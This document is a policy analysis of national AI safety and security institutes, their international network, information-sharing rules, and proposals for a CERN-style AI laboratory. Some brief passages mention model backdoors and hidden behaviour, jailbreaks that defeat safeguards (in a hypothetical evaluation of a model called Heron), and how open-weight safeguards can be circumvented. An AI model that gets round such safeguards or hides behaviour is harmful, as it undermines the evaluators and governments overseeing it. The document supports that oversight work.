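Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change from "safety" to "security" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the institute's parent body, said that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, but it would set up a team on criminal misuse with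 the Home Office. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. Its present research agenda is mostly consistent with that, since the safety institute was also concerned with alignment and control.

The institute has important limits besides its lack of legal powers. It keeps much of its research private or shares it only with certain agencies and companies. The Star reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained, while the institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both may be true if companies explain their general methods but withhold the details. Other governments could not easily find out how much the British testers know.

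### The American centre

The American institute now has its third name. The Commerce Department dropped "safety" in 2025, when it created the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". NIST's consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, which had grown to about 280 members, also dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026.

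The latest change came instead from President Trump's executive order to rename AI "super intelligence". In the autumn of 2026, the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to obey the same order.

Its mandate tells more about its purpose than the name does. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is to:

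- help develop guidelines and voluntary standards for measuring and improving security;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those relevant to hacking and to biological and chemical weapons;
- assess American and foreign systems and the state of international competition;
- look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in the systems of adversaries;
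- coordinate testing methods and evaluations with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies, among others;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and help secure American dominance of international standards.

The first two tasks would suit almost any international body. The last would fit poorly in a body with power to make rules, because the American delegates would have instructions to resist rules they found burdensome. A body that included China could hardly search for backdoors in adversaries' systems.

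For a small office, the centre has good access to American companies. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies may join the tests, some of which can take place in classified facilities.

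The centre's budget has not kept up; it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. A bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law and provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say what the centre would require. According to FedScoop, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told Obernolte in July that the centre could use more resources, especially to recruit experts whom private companies pay far better.

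The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (November 2026), the centre hired one in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials also told AP anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think the connection might bring the centre more influence and money.

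Closeness to political leaders is not unusual. The British institute belongs to the Cabinet Office, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser. The American arrangement is more worrying because it is informal and the centre has no permanent director who could object to interference. Any common body that relied on the centre's results would need some assurance that politicians had not edited them.

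### The other eight members

Japan's institute was part of the first wave, but it works differently from the British one. It describes itself as a coordinating body, not a research organisation. Its task is to bring together ministries, public research institutes and companies and to produce guidance for them. It can still contribute to technical work, and it and Singapore led the language part of the second joint test. A coordinating institute fits well with Japan's earlier role in leading international discussions on AI governance through the Hiroshima Process, which it began as G7 chair in 2023.

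Because the EU AI Office is also a regulator, only part of it does the kind of work the other members do. Araujo and colleagues identified one unit that specialised in AI safety. They also found that evaluations were central to the office's work and that it had begun working directly with other institutes. The €46.5 million start-up figure appears to cover the whole office, so it overstates what the EU spends on testing.

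France has linked existing bodies instead of building a new one. INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, brings together the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national metrology laboratory LNE and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. Each keeps its own staff and work. This arrangement is much like the Network's, except that the French government can settle disagreements between INESIA's members, while nobody can do so for the Network's.

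Canada's institute belongs to the federal industry department and does part of its research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that funds scientists at many universities. Singapore gave an existing university centre a new task. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether the centre had become an institute of the British type. The joint tests have since shown that it can design an evaluation, run it on its own platform and analyse the results, whatever its current budget.

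South Korea placed its institute inside a large public research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Australia took part in the Network for more than a year before it opened its own institute in 2026. Leung visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, who helped organise the visit, told The Star that the British institute had become a template for others. Kenya has mainly contributed people who can write and check test material in Kiswahili.

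India and China have counterparts outside the Network. India announced its IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, with a central office that distributes projects to universities and other partners. In China, several organisations had formed a Chinese AI Safety Network by 2024, but Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement. This network had no website in Chinese, and they could not tell whether the projects it listed were its own or work that its participants would have done anyway. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which acts as China's counterpart to institutes abroad. Both countries have chosen loose structures, closer to INESIA than to the British institute. If either country joined a common body, its partners would need to know which of the organisations involved could make commitments.

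### What they publish

The American centre is the most willing to publish evaluations of named models, at least when the models are Chinese. It evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. All three models are open-weight, so the centre could test them without their developers' permission. It has published far less about the American models that companies give it in confidence.

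The centre completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. Overall, the model was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which put it roughly six months behind. In hacking, it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, which put it only four months behind.

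To compare models in this way, the centre places them on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. For a difference of d points:

odds of the stronger model = odds of the weaker model × 10^(d/400)

If the weaker model solves half of a set of similar tasks, its odds of solving one are 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves about 91 per cent, while a model 100 points higher solves only about 64 per cent. The scale makes it possible to compare many models over time, but the result depends on the tasks the centre chooses.

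The findings on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 would help an agent develop tools for cyber attacks, and it refused fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models in the comparison, but it appeared to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. Even good safeguards offer limited protection in an open-weight model, because users who run it on their own computers can get round them. The report is useful evidence, but it comes from an office whose mandate includes assessing adversaries and protecting American dominance in standards. It would be more persuasive in other countries if a second institute repeated the tests, which any well-equipped member of the Network could do.

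Britain's institute also publishes evaluations. One series of tests uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that takes a skilled human about 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the attack much faster, The Star reported. The tests measure whether a model can complete a long plan, which separate hacking puzzles do not show. The institute released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

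The American centre has far more influence on methods than its budget would suggest. NIST's AI 800-3, on the statistics of evaluation, argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyse their results, because the validity of their conclusions depends on it. AI 800-4 draws on workshops and a literature review to describe how organisations monitor AI systems after release and where they run into difficulty. The Network's manual also builds on a NIST draft. As a small office in a large standards agency, the centre can draw on the agency's experience, and other members can adopt the resulting methods at little cost.

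It is unclear how much the centre will publish in future. In August, Congress began asking why the centre's reports on the safety of AI systems no longer appeared, and in November AP reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But by mid-November NIST was also listing new guidance from the centre, under its latest name, on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. The interruption may therefore affect model evaluations more than general guidance, and the evaluations would be the greater loss for other governments.

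Britain leads in open-source tools and grants. Its institute developed Inspect, free software for building and running evaluations. In July 2025 it also launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the Canadian institute, CIFAR, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several foundations and public agencies among the partners. The fund is worth about 20 million dollars, twice what the American centre receives in a year. It is also an example of pooled research, in which one institute leads and others join without a treaty or a new organisation.

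### How much of the spending is British

Only the British and American budgets are firm enough for a simple calculation. At about 1.33 dollars to the pound, the rate The Star used, Britain's £66 million is worth 88 million dollars. The American centre has 10 million:

88 / (88 + 10) = 0.90

Britain thus accounts for about 90 per cent of the members' known yearly spending. Its share of what all ten members spend must be lower, because this calculation counts the other eight as zero. The table below shows how the share changes under different assumptions. The second row spreads the lump sums for Canada, the EU and Singapore over five years, and converts currencies at 0.72 US dollars to the Canadian dollar and 1.17 to the euro.

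| Assumption | Total, million dollars a year | British share, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and the United States only | 98 | 90 |
| Canada, the EU and Singapore added, with their funds spread over five years | 124 | 71 |
| All nine other members spend as much as the United States | 178 | 49 |
| Britain and the United States only, with the American budget at $100 million | 188 | 47 |

The third row shows that even if Kenya and every other member spent as much as the United States does now, Britain would still provide about half of the money. The additional £120 million will raise its share further unless others increase their budgets too. The last row shows that one decision in Washington could change the balance, but the bill Congress has considered so far includes only a fifth of that sum.

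In money and technical staff, a common body formed today would mostly extend British capacity to the other members rather than pool ten comparable capacities. That could still be worthwhile, because the other members would gain experienced testers without each having to build a laboratory, which is difficult when so few people have the skills and companies pay them so well. Britain already shares its software, and its research fund has attracted partners.

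Britain is less important in other respects than its share of spending suggests. Singapore has led joint tests on a budget that is probably much smaller. The United States contributes methods and agreements with five leading American developers, and British money cannot replace those companies' consent to testing. This became clear in September 2026, when the US government asked for new American models to be tested in the United States first. The other members know languages, laws and local conditions that staff at a London laboratory do not.

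Relying on one national institute would also have drawbacks. The British government sets the institute's priorities, could cut its budget, and decides which sensitive findings other countries may see. Partners who wanted a say in these matters would probably have to pay for it, through a common fund or by building up their own offices.

Britain is outside the EU, so a European body limited to EU states could not count on the British institute, which is the best funded in the Network. It would begin with the AI Office, whose staff also enforce the AI Act, and with France's INESIA and any experts the other member states could provide.

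## The case for strengthening the Network

Some people would rather see the Network grow into an international body than create a new one, because the national institutes already have many of the skills and contacts that such a body would need. The United States already belongs to the Network, and members can change how it works without negotiating a treaty. Each government could also keep its most sensitive work, such as tests that draw on secret knowledge of weapons, in its own office.

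Most of the detailed plans date from the autumn of 2024, shortly before the members first met in San Francisco. CSIS compared shared definitions of safety to a measuring stick that would let governments demand more or less safety on the same scale, as they do for cars and aircraft. Without one, a company might have to prove the same product safe by ten different metrics in ten jurisdictions.

CSIS also argued that the Network was useful to Washington because it gave American officials a direct channel to the EU AI Office, which was about to draw up detailed requirements that would fall mainly on American companies. This argument should still appeal to an administration that complains of burdensome foreign rules. Microsoft funded the paper, and a large developer has an interest in facing one set of tests instead of ten, but common tests would also save work for smaller companies and the institutes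 themselves.

Other researchers stressed the strengths of technical offices. Adan, Guest and Araujo, in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thought institutes could make faster progress on standards than traditional standards organisations. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) gives similar reasons for involving them: they combine technical staff, foreign contacts and a government's ability to bring people together. In *Safer together*, an article for the OECD's AI policy website, the non-profit The Future Society added that if an AI system failed in several countries at once, institutes with agreed communication channels could exchange data and respond together.

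*AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis et al., 2024) summarises an expert workshop in Oxford. Participants suggested that a network might coordinate the institutes' work in running evaluations and developing standards. They also discussed regional institutes, which would let several countries take part through one office.

Some supporters see a stronger Network as one stage of a longer plan. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes it the second phase and compares the institutes' cooperation to the IAEA's safeguards. The comparison is weak at present because the Network's members have accepted no obligations that inspectors could check them against.

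The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that studied the Network in 2024, was sceptical about the EU's place in it. Its paper *The global AI safety institute network, explained* pointed out that more than 104 days after its launch, the EU AI Office still had no chief scientist and no head for its safety unit. The paper suggested that the office might do better to enforce the law and leave safety research to a new institution, possibly a CERN for AI.

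### Which advice the members took

The table compares the main recommendations of 2024 with what the members have announced since.

| Recommendation | Who made it | What the members have done |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a statement of goals | CSIS | Done in November 2024 |
| Develop common testing methods | CSIS, Atlantic Council | Three joint tests and a manual on automated evaluation |
| Meet about every six months | CSIS | Meetings, but no fixed timetable |
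| Let the largest contributors lead | CSIS | The United States was first chair, and Britain is now coordinator |
| Set up a small secretariat | Adan and colleagues, *Safer together* | A coordinator, with no announced staff or budget |
| Let members specialise | CSIS, *Safer together* | Informal division by subject |
| Create tiers of membership and admit more countries | Adan and colleagues | Still the ten founding members |
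| Fund some work jointly | Adan and colleagues | Separate pledges, no common budget |
| Agree on what a company's safety framework should contain | Adan and colleagues | Nothing announced |
| Leave pre-release access to national institutes | Adan and colleagues | Still the practice |

The members have mostly taken the advice that required little of them and left each free to act alone, but they have not adopted the proposals that would require shared funding or a decision about who may join. The papers' influence is hard to tell, since the founders were already planning some of these steps. For example, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published its mission statement only a few weeks after CSIS had asked for one.

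### A secretariat, and who would control it

In 2024, officials in London and Washington were organising the Network's meetings and passing information between members alongside their other work. Adan and colleagues wanted a small secretariat to take this over and give outsiders a single point of contact. Britain and the United States would probably fill the permanent posts, and one to three other members would take turns in the rest. The secretariat would have no power of its own at first.

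The Future Society compared three ways to house such an office. Members could take turns as host, as in the G7. This would spread influence, but priorities might change with each host, and the office would lose experience at every move. A permanent office in one country would have more continuity, though other members might suspect the host of setting the agenda. The office could also be part of an existing organisation such as the OECD or the United Nations, which could offer legal immunity, contributions in proportion to national income, and contacts with countries that have no institute. But its procedures might be slow, and companies might find it harder to share their models with it.

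Britain's role as coordinator is closest to the second model. Since Britain also accounts for most of the members' known spending, the other members have some reason to worry that the host will dominate. Borrowing staff from other institutes, as Adan and colleagues proposed, would help ease that worry at little cost.

Deciding how to distribute votes is harder. The Network has worked by consensus, with members free to opt in or out of projects. CSIS wanted members who contributed more to have a greater say, which would reward investment. Adan and colleagues would give full voting rights only to "core" members with an established institute or an equivalent body. Associate members could join working groups and use some shared resources but could not vote. Observers, including companies, would advise on particular projects.

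Either rule would strengthen Britain and the United States. Kenya, a founding member with no clearly established institute, might lose the equal standing it has now. This may be necessary to keep the largest contributors interested, but it would be hard to reconcile with the group's choice of inclusion as one of its four areas of work.

The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park, have a similar problem. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) found that the summits still relied on agendas set by the host and on an ad hoc secretariat, which limited their long-term effect. It recommended a more durable secretariat and more technical meetings. The Network already holds technical meetings, and it wrote its manual without a secretariat. But the manual appeared 20 months after the launch, and a permanent staff might have finished it sooner.

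### Specialists and shared results

If each institute concentrated on what it does best, the members would compete less for scarce experts. One could study how models work internally while another examined whether they help people with dangerous biology. The separate papers that the UK AI Security Institute summarised in 2026 show that members already specialise a little.

A partner may stop cooperating after an election or a diplomatic quarrel. The Future Society warned that relying too heavily on others in critical areas could have serious consequences. Some duplication is also useful in a young science. Singapore corrected its mathematics score in the first joint test only because the Americans had run the same questions. The members could sensibly divide up research and guidance writing, and still have at least two institutes run the most important tests.

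Mutual recognition would go further. Once one institute had tested a model, the others would accept its result, so the developer would not have to repeat the test in ten countries. The countries would not have to agree on how to respond to the result. Suppose Singapore gives a model 60 points out of 100 on a shared test of hacking ability. If Canada requires precautions from 50 points and Japan from 70, both can accept Singapore's score, but only Canada would require precautions for this model.

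To accept each other's test results, the institutes would need the same test settings, comparable skills and enough documentation to check each other's work. They would also have to prevent developers from choosing the most lenient or least experienced tester, because one institute's mistake would be accepted in all ten countries. A second institute could reduce this risk by repeating a sample of the tests. The July 2026 manual from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers some of these requirements, mainly the settings and documentation. The Network's members have not agreed to accept each other's results.

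### What Britain and the United States should share

Recognition also depends on how much an institute may reveal. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposed information-sharing rules for the two institutes with the best access to frontier companies. She thought sharing a good deal was in their own interest, because other institutes could then contribute more to common research, companies would face fewer conflicting demands, and developers would have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards.

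She also saw two main dangers. Companies that provide information voluntarily may stop if it is shared too widely, and leaks could help rivals or criminals, even when the information comes from safety research. Testing for dangerous abilities often requires a technique for bringing them out, which a criminal could also use. Even the result alone can show an attacker which line of work is promising.

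Her procedure starts with information that would be useful to share and asks two questions about it:

1. Might it include sensitive or proprietary material, so that sharing it would cost the institute the trust of companies?
2. If it leaked, could it help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security?

If the answer to both questions is no, the institute shares the information with the whole Network by default. If either answer is yes, the institute withholds the information from the Network for now but may still give it to a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, officials decide case by case.

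The first group, which Thurnherr called "no brainers", contains lessons on running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, and definitions of an AI incident. The "gray area" includes unfinished research, forecasts of future models' capabilities, detailed test methods, and evaluation results once the model is on the market. "High trust" information includes evaluation results from before the release, access to the unreleased model, its weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work), and reports of cyber attacks on developers.

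### One imagined evaluation

Suppose the British institute tests a model called Heron four weeks before its release. Heron solves 12 of 40 private hacking tasks (30 per cent), and 22 (55 per cent) with a prompting technique the testers developed. It refuses to answer questions about dangerous viruses, but the testers find a working jailbreak. Meanwhile, the developer tells the institute that somebody has tried to steal the model's weights.

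Thurnherr's rules cover what to share with the Network but not what to make public, so for the public the table uses the Canadian institute's advice to publish an evaluation's purpose and method but withhold anything that would help an attacker. The framework leaves room for judgement, and an official could reasonably place some items differently.

| Who receives it | Before the release | After the release |
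|---|---|---|
| The public | The institute's general methods and testing software, with no mention of Heron | The purpose of the test and a summary of the results that the developer has accepted |
| All ten members | The same, plus scoring standards and the institute's definition of an incident | Both hacking scores, the main settings, and the fact that a jailbreak defeated the safeguards |
| A few trusted allies | Both scores and a warning about the safeguards | The prompting technique, the private tasks and details of the attempted theft |
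| Nobody except the institute and the developer | The working jailbreak and any secrets of how the developer built Heron | The same, at least until the developer has fixed the fault |

Heron itself does not appear in the table because the developer decides who may test it. Its weights would stay with the developer throughout.

Most members would learn nothing about Heron in the four weeks before its public release. A government outside the trusted group could not warn its banks or hospitals that a model with much better hacking skills was about to appear. Thurnherr's caution makes sense while institutes depend on companies' goodwill, and she expected her categories to change if governments gained the power to demand information. But under these rules the Network would be an authority on methods and would get most of its information about models late.

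Sharing some methods only with certain allies would also create an inner circle within the Network. Adan and colleagues suggested that methods for national security tests might go only to institutes whose governments already share intelligence. The best-known intelligence-sharing group is the Five Eyes, made up of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. All of these except New Zealand are among the Network's ten members. The other six members, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, would have to rely on separate agreements.

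### From the G7 to the G20

Until 2026, most ideas for strengthening the Network came from researchers. Political leaders then began making plans that also depend on national institutes. At the G7 summit in Evian in June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for an international forum that would set accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, described the mood as "we need something". President Macron of France wanted the relevant national agencies to cooperate first, especially on security.

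On 22 September Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that he would make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" and promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards" (Otago Daily Times, *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*). He cited the British institute's close work with the United States and the leading developers, but said the country had to go further.

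Burnham's method follows the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. He recalled that the G20 had formed small working groups to agree on principles, which each country then put into practice, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). This would suit national AI institutes well, because each could check developers against the common principles under its own law. The G20 would also bring in China and India, which are outside the Network. But it includes Russia, whose agencies Burnham accused in the same speech of spreading disinformation, and it leaves out Singapore, which has helped lead all three joint tests.

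By the end of November the plan was called the Manchester Compact. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Smout and Piper's *UK PM Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI*, written for Reuters, reports that the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, had just asked for more international cooperation in testing new models. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, lists American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as obstacles. Independent safety checks would give the institutes more work, but the British government does not seem to have said whether the Network would take part in them.

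### Britain and Canada

The renewed partnership between Britain and Canada is more modest and easier to carry out. The two countries first agreed to work together on AI safety in May 2024, and their statement of October 2026, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, sets out three priorities. The governments will develop compatible security standards so that each can recognise good practice in the other country. They will share more information, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. Their experts will regularly discuss new capabilities, risks and test methods, and the governments will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

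This resembles what the researchers wanted for the whole Network in 2024, but it covers only two close allies. Canada would gain from British testing experience, since it had no recorded role in running the models in the joint tests. But the exchanges and joint evaluations, which would help Canada's testing most, are still only under consideration. If the arrangement works, other members could join or copy it, though most could not simply be added later because it uses Five Eyes channels.

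### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026 Macron brought together about fifty participants, some in Paris and others by video. The US Treasury secretary took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but the United States is not among the signatories listed in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

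Nine heads of state or government signed, from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Only four of the Network's ten members are on the list. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, nor did any Chinese company.

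The signatories made three main commitments. Governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of human control and misuse for cyber attacks or weapons. They will also publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public repository.

In the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build in ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to support evaluation by qualified independent testers, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

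The third is about warnings. The signatories want common categories for incidents and faster reporting of serious ones, and they will explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. Governments also promised confidential channels for employees and others who report serious risks.

The Declaration mentions the Network once, where the signatories "recognize the role" that existing networks, including this one, can play in making evaluation methods and results more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions. But they did not ask the Network to write the common framework, run the repository or report by a certain date, and they offered it no money. The Network would be an obvious choice to design the standard format, since its manual already describes what evaluators should record. Six of its members would then be working on a commitment they had not signed,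 though they could still sign later.

Libnanews (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Burnham offered the British institute's expertise, while Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, pointed to the Japanese institute's and added that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. The governments seem to agree more easily on the institutes than on any other part of the plan. The publication commitment is the most useful for judging progress, because outsiders will be able to see whether the repository exists and who has contributed to it.

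### When a large member disagrees

The main objection to all these plans is that a voluntary forum cannot act when a large member disagrees. In the autumn of 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute, then changed its mind after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. If Britain, the best-funded member, can lose access at another member's request, the other members are in an even weaker position. Adan and colleagues had seen the underlying problem in 2024. They thought companies probably cooperated with the British and American institutes because the companies had offices in those countries and felt pressure from the governments there, and the Network could not apply such pressure.

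Supporters can reply that a treaty would not solve this either, since a state that dislikes it can refuse to sign. A voluntary forum at least keeps the United States involved. American officials objected to global regulation throughout 2026, yet the American institute continued to work on common methods, as NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* shows. The other members can also proceed without the United States, as they did in the 2025 test of agents and as four of them did when they signed in Paris.

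They might add that Britain regained its access, but it did so through its own minister and its own relationship with Washington, and the Network played no visible part. The episode is better evidence for close ties between governments than for a stronger forum. Kenya or Singapore could hardly expect the same result.

The reply is convincing for measurement, where a secretariat, a common reporting format and mutual recognition would make cooperation easier. It is much less convincing for emergencies. If most members thought an unreleased American model was dangerous and the American government did not, those members could publish their concerns if they had been allowed to test the model, but they could not delay its release.

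Giving the Network more formal powers might not help, because the United States takes part in a Network that requires little of it. Binding rules on sharing or votes it could lose would give it a reason to leave, and if it left, the Network would lose the member with the most important developers. The British government will face the same difficulty with the Manchester Compact in 2027. It can write principles loose enough for Washington to accept, or ask a smaller group of countries to adopt stricter ones without the United States.

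## The case for an international laboratory modelled on CERN

Governments could set up a joint laboratory without giving anyone power over their companies. It would need money, equipment and scientists, which European states have pooled at CERN for seventy years. A country that disliked the plan could stay out while the others went ahead. The idea appeals to people who think the Network is too weak and a binding AI treaty is unlikely.

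The call for a "CERN for AI" is older than the national AI safety institutes. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) attributes it to the American scientist Gary Marcus, who wanted an AI collaboration as large as CERN, with researchers from many disciplines, ample money for basic research, and results that the whole world could use. Some later writers have used the name for a laboratory that would study the safety of other people's models, and others for one that would build frontier models itself.

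### How CERN works

CERN's founders wanted to restore Europe's standing in science after the war and have its states work together peacefully, according to *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN* (Favre, 2017). Getting from the first speech to full ratification took almost four and a half years, according to Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look*. The members have since amended the founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953).

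Each member state sends up to two delegates to CERN's Council but has only one vote. The majority required depends on the decision.

| Decision | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary business | More than half of the members present and voting |
| The budget | Two-thirds of the members present and voting |
| A new research programme, the choice of a director-general, the scale of contributions | Two-thirds of all members |
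| Admission of a new member | All members |
| A change to the Convention | Written acceptance by all members |

With 25 members, a two-thirds majority of all members requires 17 votes. A state must join at least one basic programme, but it pays only for the programmes it takes part in and generally votes only on those, so it can stay out of a project it dislikes without leaving the organisation. A member that falls too far behind with its payments loses its vote.

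Contributions depend on national income, averaged over the latest three years with statistics:

contribution = cost of the programme × (member's income / total income of the participating members)

Suppose three states with incomes of 600, 300 and 100 billion francs share a programme that costs 200 million francs a year. They pay in proportion to their incomes, so their shares are 120, 60 and 20 million. The Council may set a maximum share. If the maximum were 50 per cent, the state with the largest income would pay 100 million and the other two would pay the remaining 100 million between them. The Council may also reduce a member's contribution in special circumstances, such as a low income per head.

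CERN members that pay more do not get more votes. In the example without a limit, the two smaller states could pass a budget by two votes to one against the state that pays 60 per cent of it. CSIS, by contrast, wanted Network members that contributed more to have a greater say. CERN also discourages states from waiting for others to pay for the equipment by requiring those that join late to make a special contribution towards what the members have already built. This contribution reduces the other members' bills.

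The members accept these rules because they want to use very expensive machines. The Convention limits CERN to building and running laboratories with particle accelerators, and to organising international cooperation in the same field. Its best-known machine is the Large Hadron Collider. In *A "CERN for AI"*, a 2024 essay for the London think tank Chatham House, Elliot Jones notes that more than 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories helped to design and build it over a decade. CERN is now preparing to run an upgraded version and expects the collider's successors to be larger and more expensive.

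CERN's own staff must not take instructions from any government, and the member states promise not to influence them. Visiting scientists far outnumber the staff, and most remain employees of their universities. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), nearly 9,000 physicists were then involved in CERN's experiments, and CERN claimed that half of all particle physicists came there for their research.

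Two further rules matter for the comparison with AI. CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and its results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". Members may withhold their own information when they think sharing it would harm their security, but CERN has no similar exception for what it discovers.

### Build models or study them?

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a CERN-like body a serious option. Yoshua Bengio and other researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities wrote the paper, which describes four possible organisations, two of which would do technical work on AI models.

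The AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues would study safety but not build frontier models. It is modelled on CERN and on ITER, the international fusion project in France. Leading researchers would get large amounts of computing power, engineering support, and access to advanced models through agreements with developers. Their work would be to make models more reliable and harder to misuse. Unlike CERN, the project need not belong to governments. Ho and colleagues expected countries and companies already worried about the risks to start it, with others joining later so that its findings would be taken seriously around the world.

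The Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop AI models and distribute them to countries that commercial developers serve badly. It would probably study safety too. Its precedents include Gavi, the partnership that buys vaccines for poor countries, and the IAEA's bank of nuclear fuel; most of them are not laboratories. Access to its models could also be a reward for states that agreed to regulate AI more strictly. Ho and colleagues were unsure about both bodies. They doubted that poorer countries could make much use of advanced models without better infrastructure and education, and feared that the Collaborative might spread dangerous technology along with useful technology.

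Jones's essay for Chatham House also describes a safety laboratory. He thinks it would be unlikely to control the most capable models, so it would need access to companies' models, their training data and details of their design. It could produce things that companies have little reason to pay for, such as robustness tests, auditing tools and data for detecting harmful bias. He would also let a representative sample of people help decide what "safety" should include. Jones calls the laboratory a credible option but warns that it might be too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary.

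Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, wants a single project that does both jobs. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes that companies and countries pool their work in one civilian effort that would in time become the leading developer of AI. His "5-4-5 plan" takes its name from the top levels of three scales, for the security of model weights, for safety, and for capability. The plan has four steps, though he expects them to overlap:

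1. Design and build highly secure chips and data centres. The largest data centres today are insecure, he argues, and the secure ones are small.
2. Pool safety research. Companies would try to break each other's models and agree on a common policy for developing more powerful ones. The public would help to decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept.
3. Combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets to build AI far more capable than people.
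4. Distribute the benefits, for example through remote access or weaker versions of the model.

Brundage suggests starting with small commitments. One company might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 per cent. The contracts might take effect only once enough parties had signed, so that nobody took a large risk alone. He wants the United States to lead from the start and all countries to take part eventually.

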